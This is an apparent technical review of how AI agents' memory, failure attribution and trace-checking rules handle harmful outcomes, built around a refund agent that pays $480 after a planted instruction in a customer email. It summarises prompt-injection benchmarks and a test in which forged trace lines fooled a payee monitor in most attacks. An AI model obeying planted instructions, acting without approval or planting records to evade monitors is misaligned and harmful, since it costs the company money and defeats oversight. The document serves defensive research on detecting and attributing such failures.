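agentfootprint's *Causal memory deep-dive* describes a store that helps an agent explain earlier decisions. In the example, an agent rejects a loan application on Monday because the credit score is 580 and the minimum is 600. The store keeps the rule, both numbers and the result. When somebody asks on Friday why the application failed, a cheaper model reads the entry and gives those numbers. This is much better evidence than a model's guess about its own past behaviour, and it includes the threshold, which LangGraph's saved state omitted in the *Reckon* demonstration.

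However, it works best when a rule in the code made the decision. In the refund run, the model decided, so there would be no comparison of two numbers to store. agentfootprint also advertises follow-up answers at about a tenth of the cost with the same or better correctness, but it doesn't report a test of correctness. Retrieval could also return the wrong run. In the example, the store returns the past run whose question is most similar to the new one, and "Should we approve loan #42?" is very similar to the same question about loan #43.

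An auditor would look up the loan by its number and would need the complete record, including revoked approvals and entries that turned out to be wrong. An agent needs a few relevant entries that fit into its prompt. One store can serve both if it keeps everything and gives the agent a selection. But each entry the agent reads becomes an input to new actions, so it matters whether the entry still carries the limits of its source.

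### How a customer's claim becomes a house rule

Suppose a customer writes in an email that loyal customers get refunds without approval. At the end of the session, the harness has a model condense the conversation into notes for later runs, and one note reads "Loyal customers get refunds without approval." A week later, the agent loads the note and follows it as company policy. This can happen even if the customer believed the claim and the email contained no instructions to the agent.

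*When Memory Becomes Authority* (Zhan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "authority collapse" for cases where a stored note implies a use that its source didn't permit and the note doesn't show the difference. Every source permits certain uses of its content. For example, a customer's email can support the note "a customer said this", but it can't set a refund rule.

Zhan and colleagues built 350 pairs of conversations to measure collapse. Both conversations in a pair contain the same claim, but in one the user states it directly and in the other it comes from a source that can't authorise the later action. They had seven models turn the conversations into notes, each using seven sets of instructions, most adapted from existing memory systems such as Mem0 and Letta. Collapse occurred in 48 of the 49 combinations of model and instructions.

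That headline figure exaggerates the problem in one respect, because a combination counted even if only one of the 350 unauthorised claims collapsed. The average collapse rate was 17.8%, but it was low mainly because the models left 74% of these claims out of their notes. About two thirds of the claims they kept lost the limits of their source. The one combination without a collapse kept none of the claims.

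Collapse rose to 55.8% when the models had to keep the claim, but fell to 9.9% when they were also asked to preserve the speaker and any endorsement.

In a separate test, Zhan and colleagues gave agents a ready-made note and a task that depended on it. The labels in this test stated what the claim could authorise.

| What the agent received | Took the action without authority | Took the action with authority |
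|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 50.3% | 49.4% |
| The claim with its source described in words | 40.5% | 53.6% |
| The claim alone, with a correct label | 5.8% | 53.9% |
| The claim with its source, and a correct label | 2.7% | 53.9% |
| The claim alone, with the strictest label of any source in the conversation | 5.1% | 5.1% |

When the notes contained only the claim, the agents acted about equally often with or without authority, as expected when the notes are identical. Describing the source in words made surprisingly little difference. Agents could still act on a claim after reading that it came from a third party, but an explicit label usually stopped them.

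In the full pipeline, a model picked the message that best supported each note, and ordinary code assigned the label according to who had sent that message. Adding labels reduced the agent's unauthorised actions from 59 to zero across 350 cases, while the number of authorised tasks it completed barely changed, from 139 to 140. The researchers had used some of these cases to choose the models, but unauthorised actions also fell from ten to zero in the 70 cases they had set aside. The agent still failed 60% of the authorised tasks because labels couldn't restore information missing from the notes.

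The labelling policy was crude, because it let anything a user said authorise an action but nothing that came from a tool. A refund agent would need different rules, since its users are strangers and its most reliable facts come from the company's own database. Zhan and colleagues let each company set its own policy, but they didn't test one for this kind of agent.

### When every input counts as a source

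The last row of the table shows a general problem with lineage. The harness can log what it put into the prompt, but not which parts the model used. Anything in the prompt may influence anything in the output, so the cautious choice is to record every input as a source of every action. A refund issued after an hour of work then appears to derive from every email the agent has read that day.

Such a record is unlikely to miss a source in the prompt, but it is of little use. If the company blocks every action with an untrusted source, the agent can do almost nothing. In the test, the strictest label cut authorised actions to 5.1%. If the company only flags these actions, the supervisor gets a flag on every refund and soon stops reading the flags.

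One approach is to put less into each prompt. Rosen and Rosen (2026), in *From Agent Loops to Deterministic Graphs*, divide a task into steps that can each read only the inputs they declare in advance. Each step has an identifier computed from its specification, its inputs and the identifiers of the steps it depends on. If a source changes, the system reruns only the steps whose identifiers change. The lineage of a document is the short list of steps that fed into it.

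The researchers tested this on a policy memo about expanding remote medical appointments. When unrelated material about staff recruitment was updated, the memo correctly stayed the same in all three runs. An ordinary agent with everything in one prompt rewrote the memo each time and added recruitment material in two of the three runs. When the researchers told it exactly which source had changed, it added recruitment material in all three.

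The evidence is thin, with two tasks and three runs of each, and both researchers work at the same company, ThruWire. The system also received the dependencies that the ordinary agent lacked, so it was almost certain to leave the memo alone. Telling the ordinary agent what had changed didn't help, which is the more interesting result. Rosen and Rosen's method was also slower when an edit did affect the memo, taking 74 seconds compared with 31 to 39. It suits a report with known stages better than a support agent that decides what to look up as it goes.

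A less demanding option is to summarise each source separately. If the harness condenses the customer's emails in one model call and the company's records in another, each summary inherits only the limits of its own sources. This requires extra model calls, and a summary of the emails alone can't include the fact that they contradict the order record. The separation also ends when the agent loads both summaries into one prompt to make a decision.

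Per-claim lineage is more precise because it links each statement or argument to its own source. PACT, an existing tool that Xu and colleagues tested, does this for the arguments of tool calls. It let through only 1.4% of unauthorised first actions and 3.2% of changed arguments but, like some of the other tools, it missed every repeated approval.

In the refund run, per-claim lineage would link the $480 to the company's order record and the order number to the customer's email. Neither link is suspicious, since a support agent normally gets order numbers from customers. The planted instruction didn't need to supply any arguments because it influenced the decision to pay, which isn't an argument. An honest email asking for the same refund could produce the same links.

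## Testing which step caused an outcome

A planted instruction and an honest request can leave the same links. Telling them apart requires changing part of the run, letting the agent continue and checking whether the outcome changes. Such experiments are part of failure attribution, the task of identifying the step or agent responsible for a failed run. Many attribution methods instead have a language model read the trace and pick a step.

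### What counts as the responsible step

Researchers usually look for the decisive error, the earliest mistaken step whose correction would have made the run succeed. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng et al., 2026) gives an example in which several agents count the films that two rankings share. One agent correctly retrieves a ranking at step 12. Another compares the two rankings at step 16 but overlooks the film in tenth place, and step 19 reports five shared films instead of six. The decisive error is at step 16, because step 19 only repeats its result.

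In the refund run, the model decided to pay at step 3, and the money moved at step 4. Correcting either step would have stopped the refund, so step 3 counts as the cause under the definition because it came first. Step 1 came earlier but doesn't count, because reading a customer's email isn't a mistake. The definition therefore leaves out the planted instruction, which the company would want to know about.

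### Attribution by reading the trace

Who&When, a benchmark from 2025, contains 184 failed runs in which people marked the responsible agent and step. The best method in the original tests identified the right step only about 14% of the time, according to Shah. *TRAIL* (2025) tested models on locating and classifying errors in 148 traces. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, with 11% on the two tasks combined.

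Models have improved a lot since then. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on Who&When runs.

| Model | Right step, short runs (9 steps on average) | Right step, long runs (29 steps on average) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 52% | 36% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 51% | 25% |
| Opus 5 | 51% | 36% |
| Opus 4.8 | 46% | 39% |
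| Sonnet 5 | 43% | 29% |

The percentages are consistent with test sets of only 63 short runs and 28 long ones, so the gap between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 on long runs would be a single run. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models, which may do better. But a supervisor shouldn't act on verdicts that are wrong half the time on nine-step runs.

Zheng and colleagues also trained simple classifiers, called probes, on the internal activations of seven small open models. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on short runs, the probe identified the right step 48% of the time, compared with 13% when the researchers prompted the model directly. They conclude that the models contain information about the failure that is missing from their answers. That may be right, but the probes were trained on labelled failures and the prompted models weren't, so some of the gap could come from the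 probes learning what errors in this benchmark usually look like.

Deng and colleagues developed DeFA, which gets more information from a trace by first having a model graph which steps used which earlier results. It then marks suspicious steps, follows each error back to its source and forward to its effects, and asks a model to choose the decisive step. They tested DeFA with three models against seven other methods.

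| Method | Right step on Who&When (184 runs) | Right step on Who&When Pro (300 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| One prompt containing the whole trace | 15–18% | 68–72% |
| Best of the seven other methods | 39–44% | 72% |
| DeFA | 49–53% | 76–80% |

The graph clearly helps, but the same plain prompt gains over 50 points between the two columns, so most of the difference between them comes from the benchmark. *Who&When Pro* created its 12,326 failed runs by exactly replaying the beginning of a successful run and then injecting one fault. The point where each run went wrong is therefore known for certain, but the injected faults seem to be easy to recognise.

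*RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides good evidence of that. The team trained a small statistical model that compares words and fragments of words, without using a language model. It identified the right step in 91% of 6,257 runs from Who&When Pro, where the failures were injected. When trained on another benchmark, the same method identified the right step in only 27% of 218 naturally occurring failures. Length explains part of the drop, since the injected runs have about six candidate records each and the natural ones about 27. Even so, companies should not expect 80% or 90% accuracy on their own failures.

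Labels for natural failures are less reliable, however. *DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) re-examined 29 of the Who&When runs and found the official answer uncertain in 14. Some of these runs contained several attempts at the task, each with its own mistake. In others, one agent gave a bad instruction and another carried it out badly. In seven, the reviewers found no clear error at the marked step. GPT-5 agreed with the labels in 53% of the certain cases and 7% of the uncertain ones. A low score on Who&When therefore partly reflects disagreement about the right answer, and a higher score may partly reflect learning the annotators' habits.

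### Counterfactuals that nobody ran

The decisive error is defined by what would have happened if it had been corrected. DeFA ends by prompting a model to predict this, but it doesn't run an agent onward from the corrected step, so the prediction is an educated guess.

*DCFA* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) uses a more elaborate guess. A model writes a corrected version of the whole trace, and the method joins the corrected beginning to the original ending, then predicts the outcome of this composite. But the original ending no longer follows once an earlier step has changed, so the paper's description of the method as "counterfactual-inspired" is accurate.

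The survey *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) similarly treats records of past diagnoses and statistical patterns across runs. They can suggest that a step may have caused the outcome, but the only way to test what changing the step does is to re-run the agent under controlled conditions. Reading a run's log still helps in deciding which steps to test, especially when there are hundreds.

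### Causal Agent Replay

Shah's Causal Agent Replay tests steps by running them again. It treats a run as a structural causal model, a set of variables in which each has a mechanism that produces it from earlier ones, possibly with some chance involved. Shah writes a run as

τ = [s₀, (a₁, o₁), (a₂, o₂), …, (aₙ, oₙ), y].

At step k, the agent's state s_k consists of the system prompt, the tool descriptions and the full message history. The model samples an action a_k from its distribution π(· | s_k), and a tool returns a result o_k. The user supplies a function that gives the run a score y from 0 to 1. For the refund run, y could be 1 if money went out without an approval for that order and 0 otherwise. Shah prefers a fixed rule like this to a model's judgement, which would add its own noise.

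An intervention, written do(·), overrides one variable and leaves every other mechanism unchanged. The agent then reacts to the change as it normally would. The tool offers five interventions.

| Operation | What changes at the chosen step | Example in the refund run |
|---|---|---|
| `do_resample` | The same model decides again from the same state | Ask again at step 3, with the same email and order |
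| `do_action` | The agent takes an action that the engineer picks | Make the agent ask a manager |
| `do_observation` | A tool returns a different result | Return the email without the planted instruction |
| `do_context` | The earlier history reads differently | Add a reminder of the house rule |
| `do_policy` | Another model takes over from that step | Hand step 3 to a newer model |

Because the model's choices are partly random, the tool continues the run K times after each intervention and reports how often the bad outcome occurs, with a confidence interval. For example, if 6 of 20 continuations end in a bad refund, the estimated rate is 30%, with a 95% interval of about 15% to 52%.

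#### Why early steps look guilty

To look for the step responsible for an outcome, the tool resamples each step in turn. It keeps the recorded actions before that step and has the model generate that step and everything after it again. Resampling an early step therefore also resamples every later decision, which makes the responsible step harder to identify.

Suppose the refund agent obeys the planted instruction in 30% of attempts. It always reads the email and looks up the order, and once it has decided to refund, it always makes the call. Resampling would then give these results.

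| Step resampled | Chance of a bad refund afterwards | Change from the recorded run |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Reads the email | 30% | 70 points lower |
| 2. Looks up the order | 30% | 70 points lower |
| 3. Decides to refund | 30% | 70 points lower |
| 4. Issues the refund | 100% | None |
| 5. Writes to the customer | 100% | None |

The order lookup seems to matter as much as the decision at step 3, although the agent repeats the lookup identically every time. The lookup has a 70-point effect only because the model then makes the decision again, usually differently. The size of the effect therefore doesn't show which step caused the outcome.

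Shah's solution is the point-of-commitment rule, which picks the latest step whose confidence interval still excludes zero. This is the last step where deciding again could have saved the run. Here the rule picks step 3, and in Shah's demonstration with a support agent it also picks the decision to refund.

If the model decides and calls the tool in a single output, steps 3 and 4 are one step, and resampling can't separate them. The rule's result can also change with the number of runs. If the agent backs out at step 4 in one attempt out of 100, the result would be step 3 in a small test, where this wouldn't show up, but step 4 in a very large one.

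Resampling has a more serious problem when the agent makes the same mistake every time. If the agent always obeyed the planted instruction, resampling step 3 would always produce another refund, and no step would show any effect. Resampling measures how much the outcome depended on chance, so it is least useful for the most consistent faults. The engineer would instead have to replace the email or force a different action.

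### Sharing blame between two steps

Some failures require two mistakes. Suppose the outcome is bad only if two steps both fail, and both failed in the recorded run. Suppose also that each step, when resampled, fails independently with probability 0.3.

The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, divides a joint result among its contributors. For a set of steps S, let v(S) be the probability of a bad outcome when the steps in S keep their recorded failures and the others are resampled.

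- v(both) = 1, because both failures stay in place.
- v(first alone) = v(second alone) = 0.3, because the other step has to fail again.
- v(neither) = 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09.

The total effect of the two recorded failures is v(both) − v(neither) = 1 − 0.09 = 0.91.

The first step's share is the average increase in the probability of a bad outcome from restoring its recorded failure, when the two steps' failures are restored one at a time in both possible orders. If the first step's failure is restored first, the probability rises from 0.09 to 0.3, an increase of 0.21. If it is restored second, the probability rises from 0.3 to 1, an increase of 0.70. The average is 0.455. The second step has the same share by symmetry, and the two shares add up to 0.91.

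Shah's tool estimated the shares of two steps at 0.44 and 0.45, close to the exact value of 0.455 for each. It put the share of a third, irrelevant step near zero and the sum of all three at 0.909.

Resampling one step at a time doesn't show that the two steps are equally responsible. Resampling the first step also resamples the second, so the probability of a bad outcome falls from 1 to 0.09, a drop of 0.91. Resampling only the second leaves the first failure in place, so the probability falls to 0.30, a drop of 0.70. The two drops add up to 1.61, far more than the total effect of 0.91, and the point-of-commitment rule would select only the second step.

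The exact calculation becomes impractical for long runs because every subset of steps needs its own estimate. Five steps have 32 subsets, and 30 steps have more than a billion. The tool therefore samples random orders in which to restore the steps, pairs each order with its reverse to reduce noise, and stops when it reaches a set budget.

Shah validated both methods only on two synthetic models with known answers. One had three steps, of which only the middle one was decisive, and the other was the two-step case above. Such tests are necessary, and few attribution tools have them, but they can't show how well the estimates work on a real agent, whose steps depend on one another through thousands of words of text.

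### DoVer, REFLECT and AgenTracer

Other tools re-execute a run with a correction in it, instead of asking the same model to decide again.

Ma and colleagues' DoVer works on teams of agents led by a coordinator. It splits a failed run into separate attempts at the task and has a model propose what went wrong in each. It then edits the coordinator's plan or one of its instructions and reruns the agents three times from the saved state at that point. With GPT-4o, which is now old, 18% of the edited attempts succeeded on the harder web-research tasks, 28% on easier ones and 49% on maths problems.

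DoVer can also reject a diagnosis. In one case, the diagnosis was that an agent had failed to find a data file. DoVer instructed the agent to open the file, and it did, but the task still failed. The agent had already opened that file in the original run.

Ma and colleagues count a diagnosis as validated if at least two of the three continuations succeed, and as refuted if the agents follow the edit without making progress. Across 234 edited attempts on the web tasks, DoVer validated 49 diagnoses, partly validated 16 and refuted 46. The other 123 were inconclusive, often because an agent couldn't carry out the new instruction. One agent, for example, had no tool for scrolling to the bottom of a page.

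A validated diagnosis may still be wrong about which step caused the failure. The success rate includes continuations that might have succeeded without the edit, and a helpful hint can make a run succeed even when it is added at a step that wasn't at fault. Ma and colleagues also found that several different edits could each repair the same failure, which is one reason they measure repairs instead of accuracy at identifying the faulty step.

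The tool in *REFLECT* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) picks a suspect step, adds a repair message to the recorded conversation at that point and runs the agent again. If the outcome changes from failure to success, the tool uses that result to revise its diagnosis before making its final choice of step. Pakhomov and Nijkamp note that the experiments include placebo messages and repairs at the wrong step. These controls show whether any extra message would have helped. Lin and colleagues report that their tool was the most accurate on all four of their benchmarks among methods that use the same model as auditor.

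*AgenTracer* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) re-executes runs only to create training data. It gives an analyser model a failed run and the correct answer to the task. Starting from the first step, the analyser replaces one action at a time with a better one, and the agents continue from there. *AgenTracer* labels the first action whose replacement leads to success as the decisive error. It also injects faults into successful runs, for a total of more than 2,000 labelled failures. A model with 8 billion parameters trained on these labels beat Gemini 2.5 Pro on Who&When by up to 18%. The trained model only reads traces, so it predicts the decisive error in a new failure without re-running the agents to test it.

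Stopping at the first success is risky when outcomes are partly random. Suppose replacing a harmless step has a 10% chance of leading to success by luck. If ten harmless steps precede the real error, the search has a 65% chance of stopping too early.

### The case for an executed counterfactual

Pakhomov and Nijkamp want to make experiments of this kind the standard. They argue that anyone who claims that part of an agent's history caused its behavior should restore the agent's state partway through the run, change only that part, and let the same agent continue. Reading a finished transcript can't distinguish a cause of the failure from something that merely occurred alongside it. They would also accept a method that doesn't require a new experiment for each run, as long as someone had validated it on cases where experiments had established the cause.

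They distinguish four kinds of change to the history.

| Change | What the agent sees | Version for the refund run |
|---|---|---|
| Healed history | The same history with the fault repaired | The email without the planted instruction |
| Provenance swap | Identical words from a different source | The same instruction in a message from a manager |
| Placebo | Harmless text of the same length | An equally long passage about delivery times |
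| Counterfactual injection | A fault where there was none | The planted instruction in an honest customer's email |

The placebo is important because removing text also shortens the prompt, and length alone can affect a model. The apparent source of the text can also have a large effect. In one experiment that Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite, models responded to a wrong claim that appeared either as their own earlier thought or, in identical words, as a message from a user, tool or memory. They corrected the claim 23 to 93 percentage points more often when it did not appear as their own thought.

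#### The ActBench example

Pakhomov and Nijkamp use ActBench to show how finished runs can mislead. ActBench is a collection of 24,000 runs on 300 pairs of tasks, each made up of a harmless task and one that contains an attack. Pakhomov and Nijkamp asked which channel delivers the attacks that lead agents to act unsafely.

Among the 9,199 unsafe runs with a labelled channel, 84.9% had received the attack in a response from a service. The others had received it through local files, memory or tool descriptions. The 84.9% figure mostly reflects the benchmark's design, since services also carried the attack in 225 of the 266 labelled task pairs (84.6%), so it doesn't show that service responses are the most dangerous channel.

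Pakhomov and Nijkamp estimated that the odds of an unsafe action were 15% higher with service responses than with the local channels, after adjusting for the type of harm and the method of attack (odds ratio 1.15, 95% interval 0.63 to 2.02). The interval includes 1, which would mean no difference, so service responses could be either more or less dangerous than the local channels.

The analysis also located the moment when the agent first saw the attack in 97% of the service runs but only 69% of the local ones. Among the runs where it did, the local channels led to unsafe actions more often, in 66% of runs compared with 58%. But the researchers had required the analysis to locate that moment in at least 70% of the runs for each channel, so they declared that it couldn't answer the question. An experiment could put the same attack into both channels of the same task and compare the results.

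#### How far practice is from the standard

Pakhomov and Nijkamp had two language models classify 41 papers about agent failures. One model identified a single paper that restored a working state and continued the same agent, and the other identified three. These counts are rough because the models worked from summaries instead of the papers. DoVer, REFLECT and Causal Agent Replay execute their interventions, but without a replay certificate.

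Pakhomov and Nijkamp haven't met their own standard yet either. They designed an experiment with eight versions of an agent's history but haven't run it, and they acknowledge that the ActBench analysis doesn't apply the standard. Their argument is logically sound, but they haven't shown that executed tests lead to better repairs.

### Objections to testing by execution

#### Cost

Resampling each step of a 30-step run 20 times, and continuing to the end of the run each time, takes 9,300 model calls if each step needs one call. Having a model read the trace may take only one. DoVer and REFLECT need fewer calls because they test only the steps that a model has flagged as likely causes, but they will miss the real cause if the model didn't flag it. Resampling every step seems reasonable for a serious incident but not for every failed run.

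#### Irreversible tools

Shah leaves real tools with side effects out of scope and uses simulated ones. The engineer who uses a test copy of the payments service has to assume that the copy behaves like the original. If the real service would have rejected the refund because of a fraud alert, but the copy has no fraud alerts, the test gives the wrong answer.

#### Histories that could never occur

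Suppose an engineer restores the run after step 4 and deletes the refund from the agent's history, but the payments database still shows $480 going out. The agent may notice the contradiction and start investigating, which reveals little about the original run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp discuss this problem. Editing only the history measures the effect of what the agent reads while everything outside the history stays the same. To measure the full effect of the refund, the engineer has to restart the run from before the refund or change the history and the database together.

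Shapley estimates have a similar weakness, because combinations of steps that might never happen in practice still count towards the shares. For example, the agent might decide to ask a manager when step 3 is resampled, but if the calculation holds step 4 at its recorded action, the agent issues the refund anyway.

#### Several sufficient causes

A run may also contain two faults, each enough to make it fail. Correcting only one still leaves the run failing, so it has no decisive error under the usual definition. In this case, *DCFA* chooses the step whose correction reduces the failure most, but this doesn't help if neither correction reduces it.

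In *VERSE* (2026), injecting one fault turned 36% of runs into failures, and injecting two together turned 81% into failures. The figures can't be compared directly because the second covers only three pairs of faults. But in those pairs, the two faults together caused more failures than either one alone, so a test that changes one step at a time can easily give an incomplete account of the cause.

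#### A different agent finishing the run

The effect of a correction depends on which agent continues the run afterwards. In *Repairs for Whom?*, Liao and Liang (2026) collected failed runs by small agents, each with a fixed list of possible repairs. They tested every repair with the agent that had failed, then measured how much worse the choice of repair was when made some other way.

In a simulated household, a 14-billion-parameter model chose repairs for a 7-billion-parameter agent. Its choices lowered the agent's chance of success by 25 percentage points compared with choices based on the agent's own continuations. The larger model could recover from situations in which the smaller agent got stuck, so it was poor at identifying where the agent needed help. Continuing with the same agent at temperature zero also lowered the chance of success, by 8 to 13 points.

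These models are small and dated, and the loss was much smaller, about 3 points, on a customer-service benchmark. But the reason for the loss applies to any model. If the company has upgraded its refund agent since the incident, resampling step 3 with the new model shows what the new agent would do. The company may need the old model to find out why the refund went out.

### Testing the planted instruction

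For the refund run, the company should restore a copy of the state from just after the agent opened the email, and use a test copy of the payments service. It should then let the original model continue 100 times with the original email and 100 times with the planted instruction replaced by harmless text of the same length.

Suppose 30 of the continuations with the instruction end in an unauthorised refund, compared with two of those without it. The difference is 28 percentage points, with a 95% interval of roughly 19 to 37, so the instruction clearly makes such refunds more likely.

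The original $480 refund probably would not have happened without the instruction. If those rates are accurate, only two runs in 100 end in a refund without the instruction, so at most two of the 30 refunds would have happened anyway. The other refunds, at least 28 of the 30, or 93%, depended on the instruction. An experiment can prove this about a single run only if it reproduces the model's random choices exactly.

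If about 30 continuations in each group had ended in a refund, the planted instruction would not have been the cause. The company would then look at what else the agent had read, such as a note in memory about loyal customers.

The refund required both the model's wrong decision and a fault in `issue_refund`, which accepted an approval for another order. Resampling attributes none of the outcome to this code, because the code would accept approval 42 every time. But if the engineer uses `do_observation` to make the tool refuse the request, no money goes out, whatever the model decided. This is probably the most useful result for the company, because the company can repair the tool more reliably than it can stop the model from following strangers' instructions.

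## Checking traces against fixed rules

A deterministic check can compare an agent's stored trace with a fixed rule without rerunning the agent. For example, it can establish that step 4 broke the house rule on refunds above $100, whatever led the model to refund the order. But the result depends on what the trace contains, and in the main test of this approach, the traces lacked most of the events that the rules referred to.

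### From single calls to whole histories

The simplest rules apply to one tool call at a time. A company might forbid refunds above $1,000, or let the agent use only certain tools. Another such rule, which the refund run passes, is that a refund must cite an approval number.

Other rules can only be checked against the history of the run. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) describes two runs of a banking agent that can't be told apart from the final call alone. Both runs make the same three calls, which read the inbox, look up past transactions and send money. In the honest run, the money goes to a supplier whose account number appears in the past transactions. In the other, it goes to an account number that appears only in an attacker's email.

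A history check usually goes through the trace one entry at a time.

1. It converts the entry into facts that the rules use, such as "a manager approved order B".
2. It updates its memory, for example the list of orders approved so far.
3. It tests the rules against the new facts and the memory.
4. If a rule fails, it reports the rule and the step.

### The refund rule in temporal logic

Temporal logic is a notation for statements about the order of events. Ordinary logic combines true or false statements with "and" (∧), "not" (¬) and "if … then" (→). Temporal logic evaluates each statement at every step of a run and adds operators that refer to other steps.

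| Operator | Meaning |
|---|---|
| □ p | p is true at every step |
| ◇ p | p is true now or at some later step |
| ◆ p | p is true now or was true at some earlier step |
| p U q | p stays true until q becomes true, and q does become true |

With variables for the order (o) and the amount (x), and ∀ for "for every", the refund rule becomes:

□ ∀o ∀x ((refund(o, x) ∧ x > 100) → ◆ approved(o))

Whenever the agent refunds more than $100 on an order, a manager must already have approved that order.

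Let A be the refunded order and B the order that approval 42 covers. The history contains approved(B) and then refund(A, 480). The amount is above 100 and the history does not contain approved(A), so the check reports a violation at step 4. Without the variable, the rule would only require a manager to have approved something, and the run would pass.

Some versions of the logic add time limits, so that an approval can expire. In an example log that Kekatos and colleagues wrote, the same data export passed the check 12 hours after the user's consent but failed it 48 hours after.

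Time limits are easy to get wrong when converting a trace. One tool call can make several facts true at once, as Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues (2026) point out in *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents*. If the conversion program treats these facts as successive events, every time window shifts without any error message. Dropping irrelevant entries from the trace also makes an old approval look recent when limits count events instead of hours, as Ferrando (2026) describes in *One Monitor Does Not Fit All*.

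A check can't always tell whether a run complies with a rule before the run ends. For example, if every refund must be followed by a message to the customer, written □(refund → ◇ message), a run with a refund but no message yet may still comply. *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith, 2026) therefore uses three verdicts: satisfied, violated, and undecided. After each step, its monitor rewrites the rule to state what must still hold. A refund adds a requirement to send a message, and sending the message removes it. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) counts any requirement still unmet at the end of a session as a failure.

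### Replaying AgentDojo and STAC

Kekatos and colleagues tested temporal rules on recorded runs from existing benchmarks, without running an agent or a model. AgentDojo plants instructions in the emails, files and web pages that an agent reads while it does banking, travel, office or Slack messaging tasks. The main test used GPT-4o's runs with no defence. Of these, 6,680 were under attack and 123 had no attack. The attack succeeded in 1,931 runs. STAC contains 483 attacks, each a chain of harmless-looking tool calls that ends in a harmful one.

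The researchers wrote five general rules with the same form: a risky action needs an earlier approval, consent or confirmation.

| Rule | Risky action | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| O1 | Destroying something | Delete, cancel, purge |
| O2 | Removing a protection | Disable, unlock |
| O3 | Committing money | Transfer, pay |
| O4 | Sending data out | Send, share, upload |
| O5 | Operating a device or changing settings | Set, adjust, execute |

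A script sorted the tools into these classes by looking for keywords in their names, and found approvals the same way. In one STAC chain, the agent searched a database, read a record, called `confirm_for_deletion` and then deleted the record. The rules flagged nothing, because a confirmation came before the deletion. In another chain, the agent exported data with no approval in the log, and the rules flagged it.

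| Recorded runs | Flagged | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Successful AgentDojo attacks | 1,354 of 1,931 | 70.1% |
| STAC attack chains | 347 of 483 | 71.8% |
| Honest AgentDojo runs | 36 of 123 | 29.3% |

For STAC, the researchers also ran the rules through MonPoly, an existing program that checks logs against temporal formulas, and two other monitors, one of which has a machine-checked proof of correctness. All three flagged exactly the same 347 chains as the researchers' own checker. The checkers therefore almost certainly applied the formulas correctly, though their agreement doesn't show whether the formulas are useful.

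The rules flagged 29% of honest runs, which is far too many for automatic blocking. If one run in 100 contained a successful attack, only about 2% of the flagged runs would contain one. The problem was worst in banking, where the rules flagged 97% of successful attacks but also 79% of honest runs, because banking agents routinely move money. Kekatos and colleagues recommend using the general rules only to choose which runs a person should review. In 52% of the successful AgentDojo attacks, a rule fired before the final harmful call, so a warning could have come in time.

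### What the benchmarks never recorded

Most of the false alarms come from missing data. None of the AgentDojo runs and only six of the STAC chains contained an explicit approval, and neither benchmark had real timestamps. When a trace contains no approvals, the rule that a risky action needs an earlier approval flags every risky action. A list of risky tool names would have produced the same verdicts on AgentDojo.

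The user in AgentDojo sends one message at the start and never replies, so nobody can approve anything the agent proposes, and better software for finding approvals wouldn't have helped. In τ-bench, the airline and retail benchmark, users send about seven messages per run. Kekatos and colleagues found that the user had given explicit permission before a change in 52.5% of 1,980 recorded runs. Those runs include no attacks, so the researchers couldn't use them to measure how many attacks the rules would catch with approvals present.

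The rules improved where the trace held some relevant history. The researchers narrowed the banking rule about transfers to flag only payees who had not appeared in earlier account data. This lowered the share of honest runs flagged from 44% to 24%, but the share of successful attacks caught also fell, from 79% to 70%. With only 25 honest banking runs, the improvement amounts to five fewer false alarms. Across all the models in the archive, however, the narrower rule removed 75 false alarms from 700 honest runs.

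### Planted text that passes for a record

The narrower rule relies on earlier entries in the trace, and an attacker may have written some of them. Kekatos and colleagues added one line to the text in each flagged run, naming the attacker's account in the format of a genuine record. The check then treated the account as a known payee in 94% of the banking attacks it had previously caught. A similar rule about email recipients failed in 99% of cases. The added line changed only the result of the check, since the agent's actions were already on record.

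The remedy was to accept a payee as known only if the information was returned by a lookup the agent had made. None of the planted lines passed this test, and the rule flagged as many attacks and honest runs as before. On clean traces, the weak and strong versions gave identical results, so a company that tests its rules only on ordinary runs wouldn't notice the weakness. The remedy doesn't protect against an attacker who can forge a matching lookup or who controls the tool that answers lookups.

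A model can write that a manager has approved a refund, but as Ferrando points out, that statement isn't evidence of approval. The refund check should read approvals from the system where managers enter them and ignore any that appear only in the conversation.

### Twelve fields for a checkable trace

Kekatos and colleagues propose a minimum set of fields for each event in a trace. The second column shows these fields filled in for step 4 of the refund run.

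| Field | Refund run, step 4 |
|---|---|
| `timestamp` | Time of the call |
| `actor` | The support agent |
| `tool` | `issue_refund` |
| `action` | Refund |
| `object` | Order A |
| `recipient` | The customer |
| `source` | The email and the order record |
| `approval_id` | 42 |
| `session_id` | The session in which the run took place |
| `state_before` | Order A paid, nothing refunded |
| `state_after` | Order A refunded |
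| `trust_domain` | Outside sender for the email, company system for the order record |

The harness has all this information when it calls a tool, so recording it takes little extra work. Existing benchmarks supply the tool and action and sometimes the object or recipient, but none of the three that the researchers audited has real timestamps or records of the state before and after each call. Shah and Kathrotia's transfer records overlap with the list, since they also include sources, trust labels and approvals.

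The twelve fields are not quite enough for the refund rule. The approval needs its own event, with order B as its object. The list also has no field for the amount, so the check would have to take it from the tool's arguments or work it out from the two states. Kekatos and colleagues do say elsewhere that an approval should be tied to the exact payee and amount.

### Rules against model judges

The main alternative is to have a language model read the trace and look for violations. Alamdari and colleagues compared this with a method in which a model labels what happened at each step, such as "the agent delivered package 1", and temporal logic then checks the order of events. They tested both on logs from simulated delivery planning, cooking and science tasks, using 40 runs for each method.

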